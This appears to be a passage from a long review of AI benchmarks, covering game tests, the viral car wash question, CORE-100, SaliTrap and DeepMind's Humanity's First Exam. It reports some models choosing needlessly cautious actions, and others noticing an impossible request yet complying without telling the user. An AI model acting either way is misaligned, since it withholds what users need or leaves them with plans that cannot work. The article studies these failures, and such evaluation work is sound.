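The settings may also have weakened the relationship. GPT-5.2 wrote about 4,300 tokens a turn, while Qwen3.5 Plus, which scored 40%, wrote eight, enough for a move but not for reasoning. If Qwen3.5 Plus's benchmark scores came from a mode in which it reasons at length, part of the mismatch comes from running the model in two different ways. Reasoning can't explain all the results, though, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with only 54 tokens a turn.

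### lmgame-Bench

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested 13 models on six games, none of them Pokémon: *Super Mario Bros.*, *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush*, the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, and *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Researchers can switch parts of its harness on and off, including one that describes the screen in text and another that stores recent moves and lessons from past mistakes.

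Without the harness, 40% of game runs by models that can process images did no better than random play, while with it, 86.7% of runs beat random play. In *Sokoban*, the harness raised o3's score from 2 to 8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1 to 4.3, but GPT-4o scored zero either way. A common harness can reveal differences between models that don't show when nearly all of them fail.

The researchers also checked whether models had memorized scripts, a check the Pokémon streams lacked. In *Ace Attorney*, models that could reproduce more of the published dialogue tended to score higher. That link disappeared once the researchers replaced names, reworded the text and required explicit reasoning.

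The researchers then tried to predict how eight of the models would rank in each game from the models' scores on benchmarks of language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for *Sokoban*, 0.86 for *Candy Crush*, 0.85 for *Ace Attorney* and 0.83 for *Tetris*, but only 0.30 for *Super Mario Bros.* and 0.25 for *2048*.

The high figures are less impressive than they look, because each prediction used five adjustable weights and a constant to fit just eight models. If the weights could take any value, such a formula would typically reach about 0.85 even on random numbers. The published weights are all zero or positive, which makes a lucky fit less likely, and the poor results for two games show that a good fit wasn't guaranteed. But the researchers did not test the formulas on models left out of the fitting. *General Modular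 Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) also reports a strong link between *Sokoban* and benchmarks of mathematics and coding, but it shares so much of its method and wording with *lmgame-Bench* that it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

A training experiment in *lmgame-Bench* suggests a different reason for the link. Training a small Qwen model on a simplified *Sokoban* raised its score on that game from 11.3% to 24.2%. The model also improved at stacking blocks and at finding products in a simulated online shop, but not at grade-school mathematics, and training on mathematics barely helped with *Sokoban*. Strong models may do well at both because their developers improved many abilities at once, which may also be why better models drew better pelicans.

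### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

PokéAgent's low correlations and *lmgame-Bench*'s high ones measure different things. Karten and colleagues compared battle results with one benchmark at a time, or with two numbers calculated from the benchmarks alone. *lmgame-Bench* combined five kinds of benchmark and chose the weights separately for each game to fit its results. This method would produce higher figures even from the same data.

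The games also differ in that *Sokoban*, much like a mathematics problem, has no hidden information, chance or opponent, while a Pokémon battle has hidden information, luck and an opponent who adapts. Luck makes scores noisier, which weakens their correlation with any other measure. This explanation fits the two games that *lmgame-Bench* predicted poorly. *Super Mario Bros.* scores varied widely between runs of the same model. In *2048*, where new tiles appear at random, every model using the harness scored between 105 and 129, not far above the 100 of random play, so there was little difference between models to predict.

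Neither result applies directly to the streams. A Showdown battle lasts 20 to 100 turns and requires no exploration, while finishing *Pokémon Red* depends mostly on navigation and remembering earlier events. Testing whether finishing the game predicts general ability would require many models to each play it in full several times on the same harness. The exploration track is the closest attempt so far, but it ends at the first of eight gyms.

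## February 2026: the car wash question and its controlled follow-ups

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash a car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The post reached Hacker News, where it received 1,499 points and 943 comments, according to Jo.

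Unlike an altered river-crossing puzzle, the car wash question leaves out the decisive fact, and most people supply it without noticing. The models' reasons made the wrong answers funnier. For example, IBM quoted one answer in which the reason for walking was that starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer.

### Fifty-three models, ten runs each

Four days later, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported a much larger trial by Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one gateway. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its choice. On the first try, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times.

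| Correct out of 10 | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

The share of correct answers hardly changed with repetition. It was 11 out of 53 (21%) in the first round and 106 out of 530 (20%) in the second. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. Fewer models did pass, but that was because they now had to be right ten times in a row.

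The ranking is odd for a test of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and cheap model, answered correctly every time, while GPT-5.2 never did. GPT-5 also scored higher than its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Opper used each provider's default settings, which allow different amounts of reasoning, so some of the zero scores may reflect the setting more than the model. IBM's Chris Hay said that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking switched off.

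Some right answers came with absurd reasons. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It gave the same argument in the next ten runs but concluded "walk" every time. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Opper has a commercial interest in how people read these results, because its article recommends adding examples and background to prompts, a service it sells. The trial didn't test whether this helps with the car wash question. Opper published the data from every run, so others can check the counts.

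### Is the question ambiguous?

Opper also had the company Rapidata ask 10,000 people to choose between the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich claims that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by Opper's figures seven models scored above 71.5%, so people beat 46.

Defenders of the models say the question is unclear because it doesn't specify where the car is or that it will be washed at the car wash. Someone who asks whether to walk or drive also seems to have a real choice, which suggests an unusual situation, such as the car already being there. If so, the 28.5% of people who chose "walk" may have understood the question differently.

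The respondents may also have answered carelessly. Wunderlich describes them as having two buttons and no time to think, and their taps don't show why they chose an answer.

The models' explanations are better evidence, and they mostly count against the ambiguity defence. Jo sorted the wrong answers from the February study by their reasoning. About 70% treated the question as one about distance, and about 20% added arguments about fuel or the environment. The remaining 10% or so acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. None of Jo's categories is for answers that assumed the car was already there, which would have been a good reason to recommend walking.

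In another version, Jo removed most of the ambiguity by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car, a 2022 Honda Civic, was parked in the driveway. The model then answered correctly in 6 of 20 runs, up from none, so uncertainty about the car's location can explain only some of the failures.

### A prompt that worked until it had company

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. It had answered "drive" when every other assistant Jo tried said "walk". To find out why, Jo tested Sonnet 4.5 with different combinations of the kinds of instructions InterviewMate uses, running each combination 20 times. The distance to the car wash was 100 metres instead of 50.

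| Added to the question | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Role (an expert adviser) | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 |
| All of these and further background | 20 |

Job applicants use the STAR method (situation, task, action, result) to structure interview answers. Jo thinks the task step made the difference because it forces the model to write down what the trip is for. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" is the natural conclusion. The task was about getting the car there in all 17 correct STAR answers and about the person in the three wrong ones.

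Jo attributes another 10 percentage points to the facts about the user and the last 5 to the further background. Together, those gains are three runs, from 17 to 20, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 23% of the time.

In March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested whether STAR still worked inside InterviewMate's real prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ten-line STAR prompt scored 20 out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a repeat. Inside the long prompt, the same STAR instructions scored 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo withdrew the earlier suggestion that the February results supported the product's design.

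Jo argues that the long prompt makes the model answer before it reasons. The prompt includes instructions such as "Lead with specifics" and sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers. In one manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the STAR steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That example is not typical of the failures. In the version that scored zero, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model did not go on to reason correctly after committing to the wrong answer. The long prompt also tells the model to play a job candidate answering an interviewer. Jo didn't remove the instructions one at a time, so any of them could have caused the drop.

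Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without added instructions, so it is unclear how much STAR contributed to the perfect score. But the difference between 100% and 0% is far too large to be chance. A product's hidden instructions can therefore determine whether the same model passes, and a screenshot doesn't show them.

### Moving the car wash

The distance shouldn't matter to a model that understands the car has to be at the car wash. *I want to wash my car*, a poll Opper ran after its original trial, put the car wash 8,500 metres away, and 44 of 46 votes were for driving. The published explanations included the time and effort of walking that far. A model can therefore give the right answer by judging whether the distance is walkable, which is also how it gets the 50-metre version wrong.

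*The Model Says Walk*, by a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, measured this effect in seven open-weight models. The researchers asked the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

They didn't have the models write an answer. Instead, they calculated how likely each model was to continue with "walk" or "drive", and took the logarithm of the ratio:

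s = ln(p(walk) / p(drive))

The score is zero when both words are equally likely, about +2.3 when "walk" is ten times as likely, and about −2.3 when "drive" is. If the need for the car determined the decision, the score for the car wash would be negative and roughly the same at every distance.

For every model, both scores fell as the distance grew, and the car wash score was lower than the coffee shop score by a roughly constant amount. At 10 metres, for example, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash. Needing the car cut the odds in favour of walking by a factor of about 33, but they were still about 134 to 1. The model switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

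Six of the seven models preferred walking to a car wash 100 metres away in all six wordings. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the exception, preferring to drive to the car wash at every distance. But it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so a small shift was enough for it to choose "drive" for the car wash (−2.1). If tested only on the viral question, it would have looked like the one model that understood the problem.

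A flat line is a demanding standard, because a sensible person who is fairly sure, but not certain, that the car is at home would also be more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres. A sloping line is therefore not a mistake in itself, but the other six models were wrong to recommend walking at short distances.

The scores also reflect the model's immediate answer, before it writes any reasoning, and a full answer can differ. In Opper's trial, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one of ten runs.

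The same researchers wrote 500 everyday questions to see where else such mistakes happen, and tried them on 14 models. Questions like the car wash one, in which an object has to be at the destination, were the hardest, and the models got 61.5% of them right on average. They did much better when the obvious choice failed for another reason, such as a closed shop or a sofa too heavy to carry, with averages between 82% and 93%.

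### Changing one fact

If driving is always the right answer, none of these tests can show whether a model that answers "drive" has inferred that the car has to be there or simply defaults to driving. A tester can check by asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that made the inference should now answer "walk", while one that defaults to driving will still answer "drive".

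CORE-100, the main benchmark in *The Model Says Walk*, consists of 100 pairs of questions. Each pair contains the same question with and without the decisive fact, to test whether the model's answer changes. In one pair, the only change is that a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry.

Five people judged each version of each question. The researchers kept a pair of versions only if at least four people agreed on the best action for each version and the edit reversed that action. The car wash question apparently didn't qualify, because the scenario listed under its number failed this check even after a rewrite. The problem may have been in the edited version, so this doesn't prove that the viral question is ambiguous.

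Ten models then answered every version seven times by choosing between two options. One option is the constraint-heavy action, the more cautious choice that meets the hidden requirement, such as driving. The benchmark uses two rates:

- p_A is how often the model chooses the constraint-heavy action when the requirement applies, so that this choice is right.
- p_R is how often it chooses the same action when the edit has removed the requirement, so that this choice is wrong.

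The difference between them is the model's selectivity, S = p_A − p_R. Paired accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions, which equals (1 + S)/2. A model that always chooses the cautious action has p_A = p_R = 1. It gets a perfect score on an ordinary test like the viral question, but its selectivity is 0 and its paired accuracy is 50%, the same as a model that flips a coin.

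Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest p_A of the ten models, 1.00, meaning it never missed a requirement that applied. But its p_R was 0.18, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its paired accuracy was (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. It ranked fourth on both of these measures.

| Model | p_A | p_R | S | Paired accuracy | p_A, car-wash type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
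| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | |

The order of the top four isn't settled, because the margins of error overlap heavily. Selectivity could plausibly be from 0.74 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The human figures are also inflated, because they come from the same ratings used to select the benchmark's questions.

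The result that all ten models share is more reliable. Each model chose the cautious action when it was unnecessary more often than it missed a real requirement, so every model scored higher on p_A alone than on paired accuracy. A model can therefore pass the viral question just by defaulting to the cautious action.

Paired accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but one is often worse in practice. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the card, but walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. A user who mainly wants advice that works could reasonably prefer Opus 4.6 to the models ranked above it. The lower score matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model responds to the requirement at all.

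The last column shows that the original problem remained in July 2026, when the researchers tested the models. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of its answers to questions like the car wash one, although it almost never missed the other kinds of requirement. On a question about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose "drive" 46% of the time on average.

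### Fixes that only add caution

Driving was the correct answer in every run of Jo's prompt studies, including those that used STAR, so a prompt that made Sonnet 4.6 recommend driving everywhere would also have scored 100 out of 100. CORE-100 was designed to close this gap.

The CORE-100 researchers did test similar instructions on both versions of their questions. They told the models to think step by step, to list what must be true for the goal to succeed, or to break the goal into steps. Testing these three prompts on four models gave 12 comparisons, and only one showed a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. The gain was small, with breaking the goal into steps raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.88. These models already had a high p_A, so the prompts had less room to improve them than STAR had with Sonnet 4.5.

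A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's p_A but raised its p_R by 0.31, cutting its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. A test containing only questions like the car wash one would not have shown this drop.

Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It graded all 480 correctly when its instructions described only the question and the correct answer. When the instructions also described the original hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions of the question where that requirement no longer applied.

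### Impossible requests

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute the viral mistake to what they call salience bias, in which prominent details such as a distance distract a model from what the task requires. Their July 2026 benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The requests also contain numbers that can prompt the model to calculate something.

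A model passes only if it points out the impossibility and does not then supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 44.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

These percentages don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tried each request on a strong model, rewrote it if the model spotted the problem, and kept versions that the model failed. They acknowledge that they aimed to expose weaknesses.

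DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came first on CORE-100, scored only 14.4% on SaliTrap. CORE-100 offers two options, one of which is right, while SaliTrap requires the model to object to the request. A model that is good at choosing between walking and driving may still fail to tell a user that their plan is impossible.

Many answers support that explanation, because the model noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognizing the trap, but their calculation leaves out the cases where the model recognized the trap and correctly refused. Including them lowers the figure to about 56%, which is still high.

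They also argue that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. They took answers in which four models had noticed the trap but complied, then asked again, either pointing out the problem or asking about the underlying fact on its own. Each model got more than 90% of these follow-up questions right. That is to be expected, since the models had already shown in their first answers that they saw the problem. The result is weak evidence about the answers that never mentioned the impossibility, which were more common than knowing compliance for most of the models.

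A general instruction to check first whether the task was feasible raised the scores of both models tested with it. Here, too, every request contained a trap, so a model could have raised its score by objecting to everything. A proper test of the instruction would also need matching requests that are possible, such as carrying water in an ordinary spoon.

### After the question became famous

IBM's Marina Danilevsky said that people could no longer reproduce the car wash failure because the question had been on Reddit and models had learned it. That was true of some models at most. In one later poll, Opper recorded 37 of 50 models choosing to walk, and in another 28 of 44 did. The panels included older models such as Llama 3.3 70B, so these totals don't describe the best models at the time.

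Publicity can spoil the test even if a model has not been trained on the question. One answer in a further Opper poll recommended driving and added that top models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 "pass the test". The answer included numbered references, so the model had evidently looked the question up.

In tests from July 2026, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on CORE-100's car-wash-type questions, while GPT-5.4 failed more than half the time. The newest models in the SaliTrap study, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026 and are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. A correct answer to the original question from either of those newer models would be weak evidence, because the question and its answer are widely available online. A new pair of questions, one that requires taking the car and one that doesn't, would be a much better test.

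## November 2026: a benchmark built from viral failures

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people would find easy. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test of expert knowledge from early 2025. A contributor to the older test explains in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that it excluded questions ordinary people could easily answer, even if every model got them wrong. The contributor had tried asking for hyperfactorials (the hyperfactorial of 3 is 1^1 × 2^2 × 3^3 = 108). All the models failed on some fairly low numbers, but the judges ruled the question too simple.

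### From posts to questions

Kelly and colleagues began with posts that showed an elementary mistake and had spread on X and Reddit after the release of a leading model. The mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They left out image generation because they wanted answers they could grade objectively, which would have excluded the test of drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

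They then tried out 500 questions from social media, public lists of failures and elementary-level exams. Many of these tested several skills at once, so they replaced the five areas with 23 narrower categories and wrote new questions for each. Of these new questions, which they call seeds, 321 met all their requirements. The finished benchmark has 136 families in 20 of the categories. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

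Thirteen families test whether a model can obey restrictions that go against its usual way of writing, while only three test simple arithmetic. More than half of the questions (316) come with an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Each seed was supposed to test a single skill, so that a failure would point to its cause. The neon sign shows how hard that is. A model has to read the words, find the third letter of each, recognize its colour and list the colours in order, and a mistake at any step produces a wrong answer.

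### Why some questions spread

Seeds also had to meet three "virality criteria". Simplicity means the task and the mistake are easy to explain. Relatability means people can solve the task with common sense or by looking. Shock value means a failure looks absurd for a model so capable at other things.

These criteria explain the success of the strawberry and car wash questions well. Each question fits in a line or two, anyone can check the answer, and the mistake is startling in a product advertised for advanced work. Failures on RULER's variable-tracking task lack that shock value because few people know how well a model should trace X3 back to 12345 through a very long text.

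A failure is more shocking when people expect the model to do well. This may be why such posts tend to follow a release, when the developer has just told everyone how good the new model is.

The criteria fit the other community tests less well, because those didn't need a failure to be interesting. Kamradt's needle test produced a chart that people could read at a glance, while the pelican drawings and Pokémon streams let them watch models improve. As with the viral questions, people can judge the results without technical training and repeat the tests whenever a new model comes out.

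When a test spreads because its results are shocking, people share it only if models fail. They are therefore selecting which questions to post, as well as which runs. If users ask a new model 1,000 easy questions and it answers 990 correctly, only the ten failures spread. Someone who knows the model only from social media then sees it fail every easy question they come across, even if each screenshot shows how the model typically answers that question.

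### Right at least once, or right every time

The benchmark scores models on whether they keep getting easy questions right. It builds on two measures:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs are correct.

Pass@k and pass^k are both averages over all the tasks in a benchmark, and they are equal for a single run. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes simulated customer service, introduced pass^k. The paper describes pass@k as suitable for tasks like programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. Pass@k also suits mathematics with computer-checked proofs, where one success in a thousand attempts is enough. But a customer who asks about a refund gets one answer and usually can't check it.

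If a model answers a question n times and gets c answers right, the estimates for that question are as follows, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

DeepMind ran each question six times. With k = 4, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. If five runs were right, only five of those 15 choices leave out the wrong run, so pass^4 is one third.

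| Right answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The choice of measure can change how good a result looks. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese chess, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of single runs. It solved 38.7% of the cases at least once in three runs, but only 5.9% all three times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

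Humanity's First Exam applies the stricter rule to whole families. For family pass^4, a model must answer each of the four related questions correctly four times, so all 16 answers must be right. Faisal describes the lenient version, family pass@4, as solving a family at least once. If one right answer among the 16 is enough, even a model that guessed between two options would pass almost every time.

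### The results

DeepMind tested 18 models without web search or code. The five best got 96% to 98% of single runs right and scored 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single runs and 92.4% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came next. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis had ranked first overall, scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

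Kelly and colleagues subtract family pass^4 from family pass@4 and call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. They use it to ask whether models lack an ability or have it but don't use it consistently. But the 12 models in their main comparison all scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, so the gap is almost the same as the share of families a model fails under family pass^4. If one right answer in 16 is enough to pass a family under family pass@4, a high score also doesn't show that a model can solve all four variations.

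#### Sixteen answers in a row

If Astra's errors were independent, its single-run accuracy of 97.8% would give it 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time (0.978^16), well below its actual score of 92.4%. At 96%, the lower end of single-run accuracy for the top five, the figure would be 52%, yet none of the five scored below 80.5%.

The errors must therefore cluster in some families. For example, a model might answer correctly every time in 90% of families and 80% of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 98%, but its family pass^4 would be about 90%.

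Astra's errors were also concentrated in a small share of the 16-answer sets. It got 2.2% of answers wrong, or about 0.35 per set, but only 7.6% of sets contained any error. Those sets therefore averaged 4.6 wrong answers (0.35 / 0.076), compared with about 1.2 if the errors had been independent.

A model that always failed one variation and always solved the other three would get four of 16 answers wrong. Much of Astra's shortfall could therefore come from questions it consistently gets wrong, rather than from answers that change between runs. Family pass^4 counts both as unreliability, although a user who reruns a question can catch only the answers that change.

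Other research also finds that errors cluster. If its errors had been independent, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 53% and 1% in the Chinese chess benchmark, instead of 38.7% and 5.9%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives every task its own success probability to account for this clustering. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that three small or cheap models failed systematically on grade-school problems whose numbers could be changed. They needed up to 156 times fewer runs when they concentrated on the problems most likely to cause errors than when they sampled uniformly.

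Faulty questions would also produce clusters, because a wrong reference answer would make every model that answers correctly fail the family. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found that such errors were common in existing benchmarks and could hide real failures. Astra lost the equivalent of only about ten families out of 136, so a few bad questions would matter. DeepMind's human check reduces this risk, at least for the seeds, by requiring three or more of four people to answer each one correctly.

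Those people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than any of the top five models. The comparison isn't exact, because the human figure covers only the seeds. Some mistakes by both people and models may also have been careless. The people weren't held to the 16-answer rule, and someone who was right 90.8% of the time with independent errors would pass it only about 21% of the time. The results don't show that people are more reliable than the best models on these questions.

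#### Mostly mistakes about pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The two largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

This is partly because 58% of the questions include an image. Even after adjusting for that, models were at least about twice as likely to get an image question wrong as a text question. More reasoning also helped much less with images than with text, possibly because a model that misperceives the picture at the start bases its later steps on the same mistake.

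The strawberry, car wash and river crossing questions are text only. A model could get much better at questions like these and gain little on this benchmark, because most of the remaining errors are on questions with images.

#### How firm is the ranking?

With 136 families, Astra's score has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points either way from chance alone. The Chinese chess benchmark showed how unstable such measures become on small sets. In random draws of ten of its 119 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for solving a case three times out of three was zero about half the time.

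Rojas (2026) also cautions in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that scores depend on how much reasoning each model does, so the ranking can change with the settings. Rojas adds that easy questions cover a narrow range of what people ask, and that a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles messy research or long programming tasks.

### Chosen because a model failed

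DeepMind's selection rule limits what the scores can show more than either of these reservations. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues ran every candidate seed four times on each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The benchmark therefore has some of the same selection bias as social media, where questions that models answer correctly disappear.

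The rule is fairly mild, because a question could stay in if even one of the 20 answers was wrong. If each of the five models answered a question correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, this would happen 33% of the time. At 99.9%, it would happen only 2% of the time. Humanity's Last Exam was stricter. Its organizers rejected a question if a leading model could answer it (University of Sydney, 2026), which is why models scored so low on it at first.

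Selecting questions this way makes sense because the best models would probably get almost every ordinary easy question right, so their scores on such questions would barely differ. But the benchmark's scores therefore can't estimate how often a model gets easy questions wrong in general. Rojas writes that the best model still gets roughly one in 13 easy questions wrong, but that figure counts families of questions. A model fails a family if it gets just one of 16 answers wrong, and the families were developed from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

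Suppose DeepMind had started with 10,000 easy questions and the five models had answered 9,000 of them perfectly. Readers could infer almost nothing about a model's performance on those 9,000 from its score on the other 1,000. Estimating its error rate in ordinary use would require knowing how many candidate questions the rule removed and how often people ask questions like the ones it kept.

Selection could also affect the comparison between developers. Gemini and Claude models each had eight chances to fail a candidate question, but GPT models had only four. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, the benchmark may contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude. This could partly explain why OpenAI placed first and second. The effect may be small, and many seeds probably got in because Flash-Lite, the cheapest Gemini model of the five, failed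 them.

### The case for testing easy questions

Kelly and colleagues argue that people can't hand over automated or critical work unless they are confident that a model will get it right every time. Most benchmarks don't measure this reliability. In *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, an earlier version of their paper, Vendrow and colleagues blame the habit of discarding benchmarks once models score close to 100%, without looking closely at the last few errors. They cleaned up 15 popular benchmarks and ran leading models on them again, and the models still failed some elementary word problems.

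Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will probably make a mistake somewhere in a job of 35 steps, and one that is right 96% of the time will probably make one in a job of 17. If errors cluster in certain kinds of work, some jobs would succeed almost every time, while others, perhaps those that require counting objects in a photograph, would fail repeatedly. A company could find the jobs that keep failing by testing its own tasks repeatedly before it relies on a model.

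Some uses need far more reliability than this benchmark can measure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim and colleagues, compares models that make one error in 1,000 answers (99.9% reliability) with models that make one in 100,000 (99.999%). DeepMind collected 3,264 answers from each model, and a model that got them all right could still be wrong about once in 1,100 answers.

Studies disagree on whether reliability needs special attention or improves as models do. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares 15 agents on two benchmarks and finds that recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found the opposite in a study of fault diagnosis. Moving from OpenAI's Luna to its stronger Sol model raised the share of cases solved at least once in three runs by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it reduced the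 share solved in some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%.

Princeton's score combines consistency with robustness, safety and how predictable an agent's failures are, while the diagnosis study measures only consistency, for two models on one kind of task. Humanity's First Exam agrees more with the diagnosis study, since strong and weak models differ on the exam's questions almost entirely in how regularly they succeed.

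### Asking the public for new failures

DeepMind has published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private to keep them out of training data, a protection that viral tests lack. The questions will still become easier for models as they improve, so DeepMind is also asking the public for new ones.

Anyone can enter a competition on Kaggle, Google's site for data-science contests, by submitting everyday questions that current models get wrong. The competition is open until 15 December 2026, and the prize is $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise. DeepMind expects the winning questions to help shape later versions of the exam.

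The competition turns the existing habit of posting model failures on social media into a steady supply of test questions. It also selects for failures again, since a question that models answer correctly can't win. A new version built from the winners would be harder for today's models by design, and a model could score lower on it than on the current version without having become less reliable.
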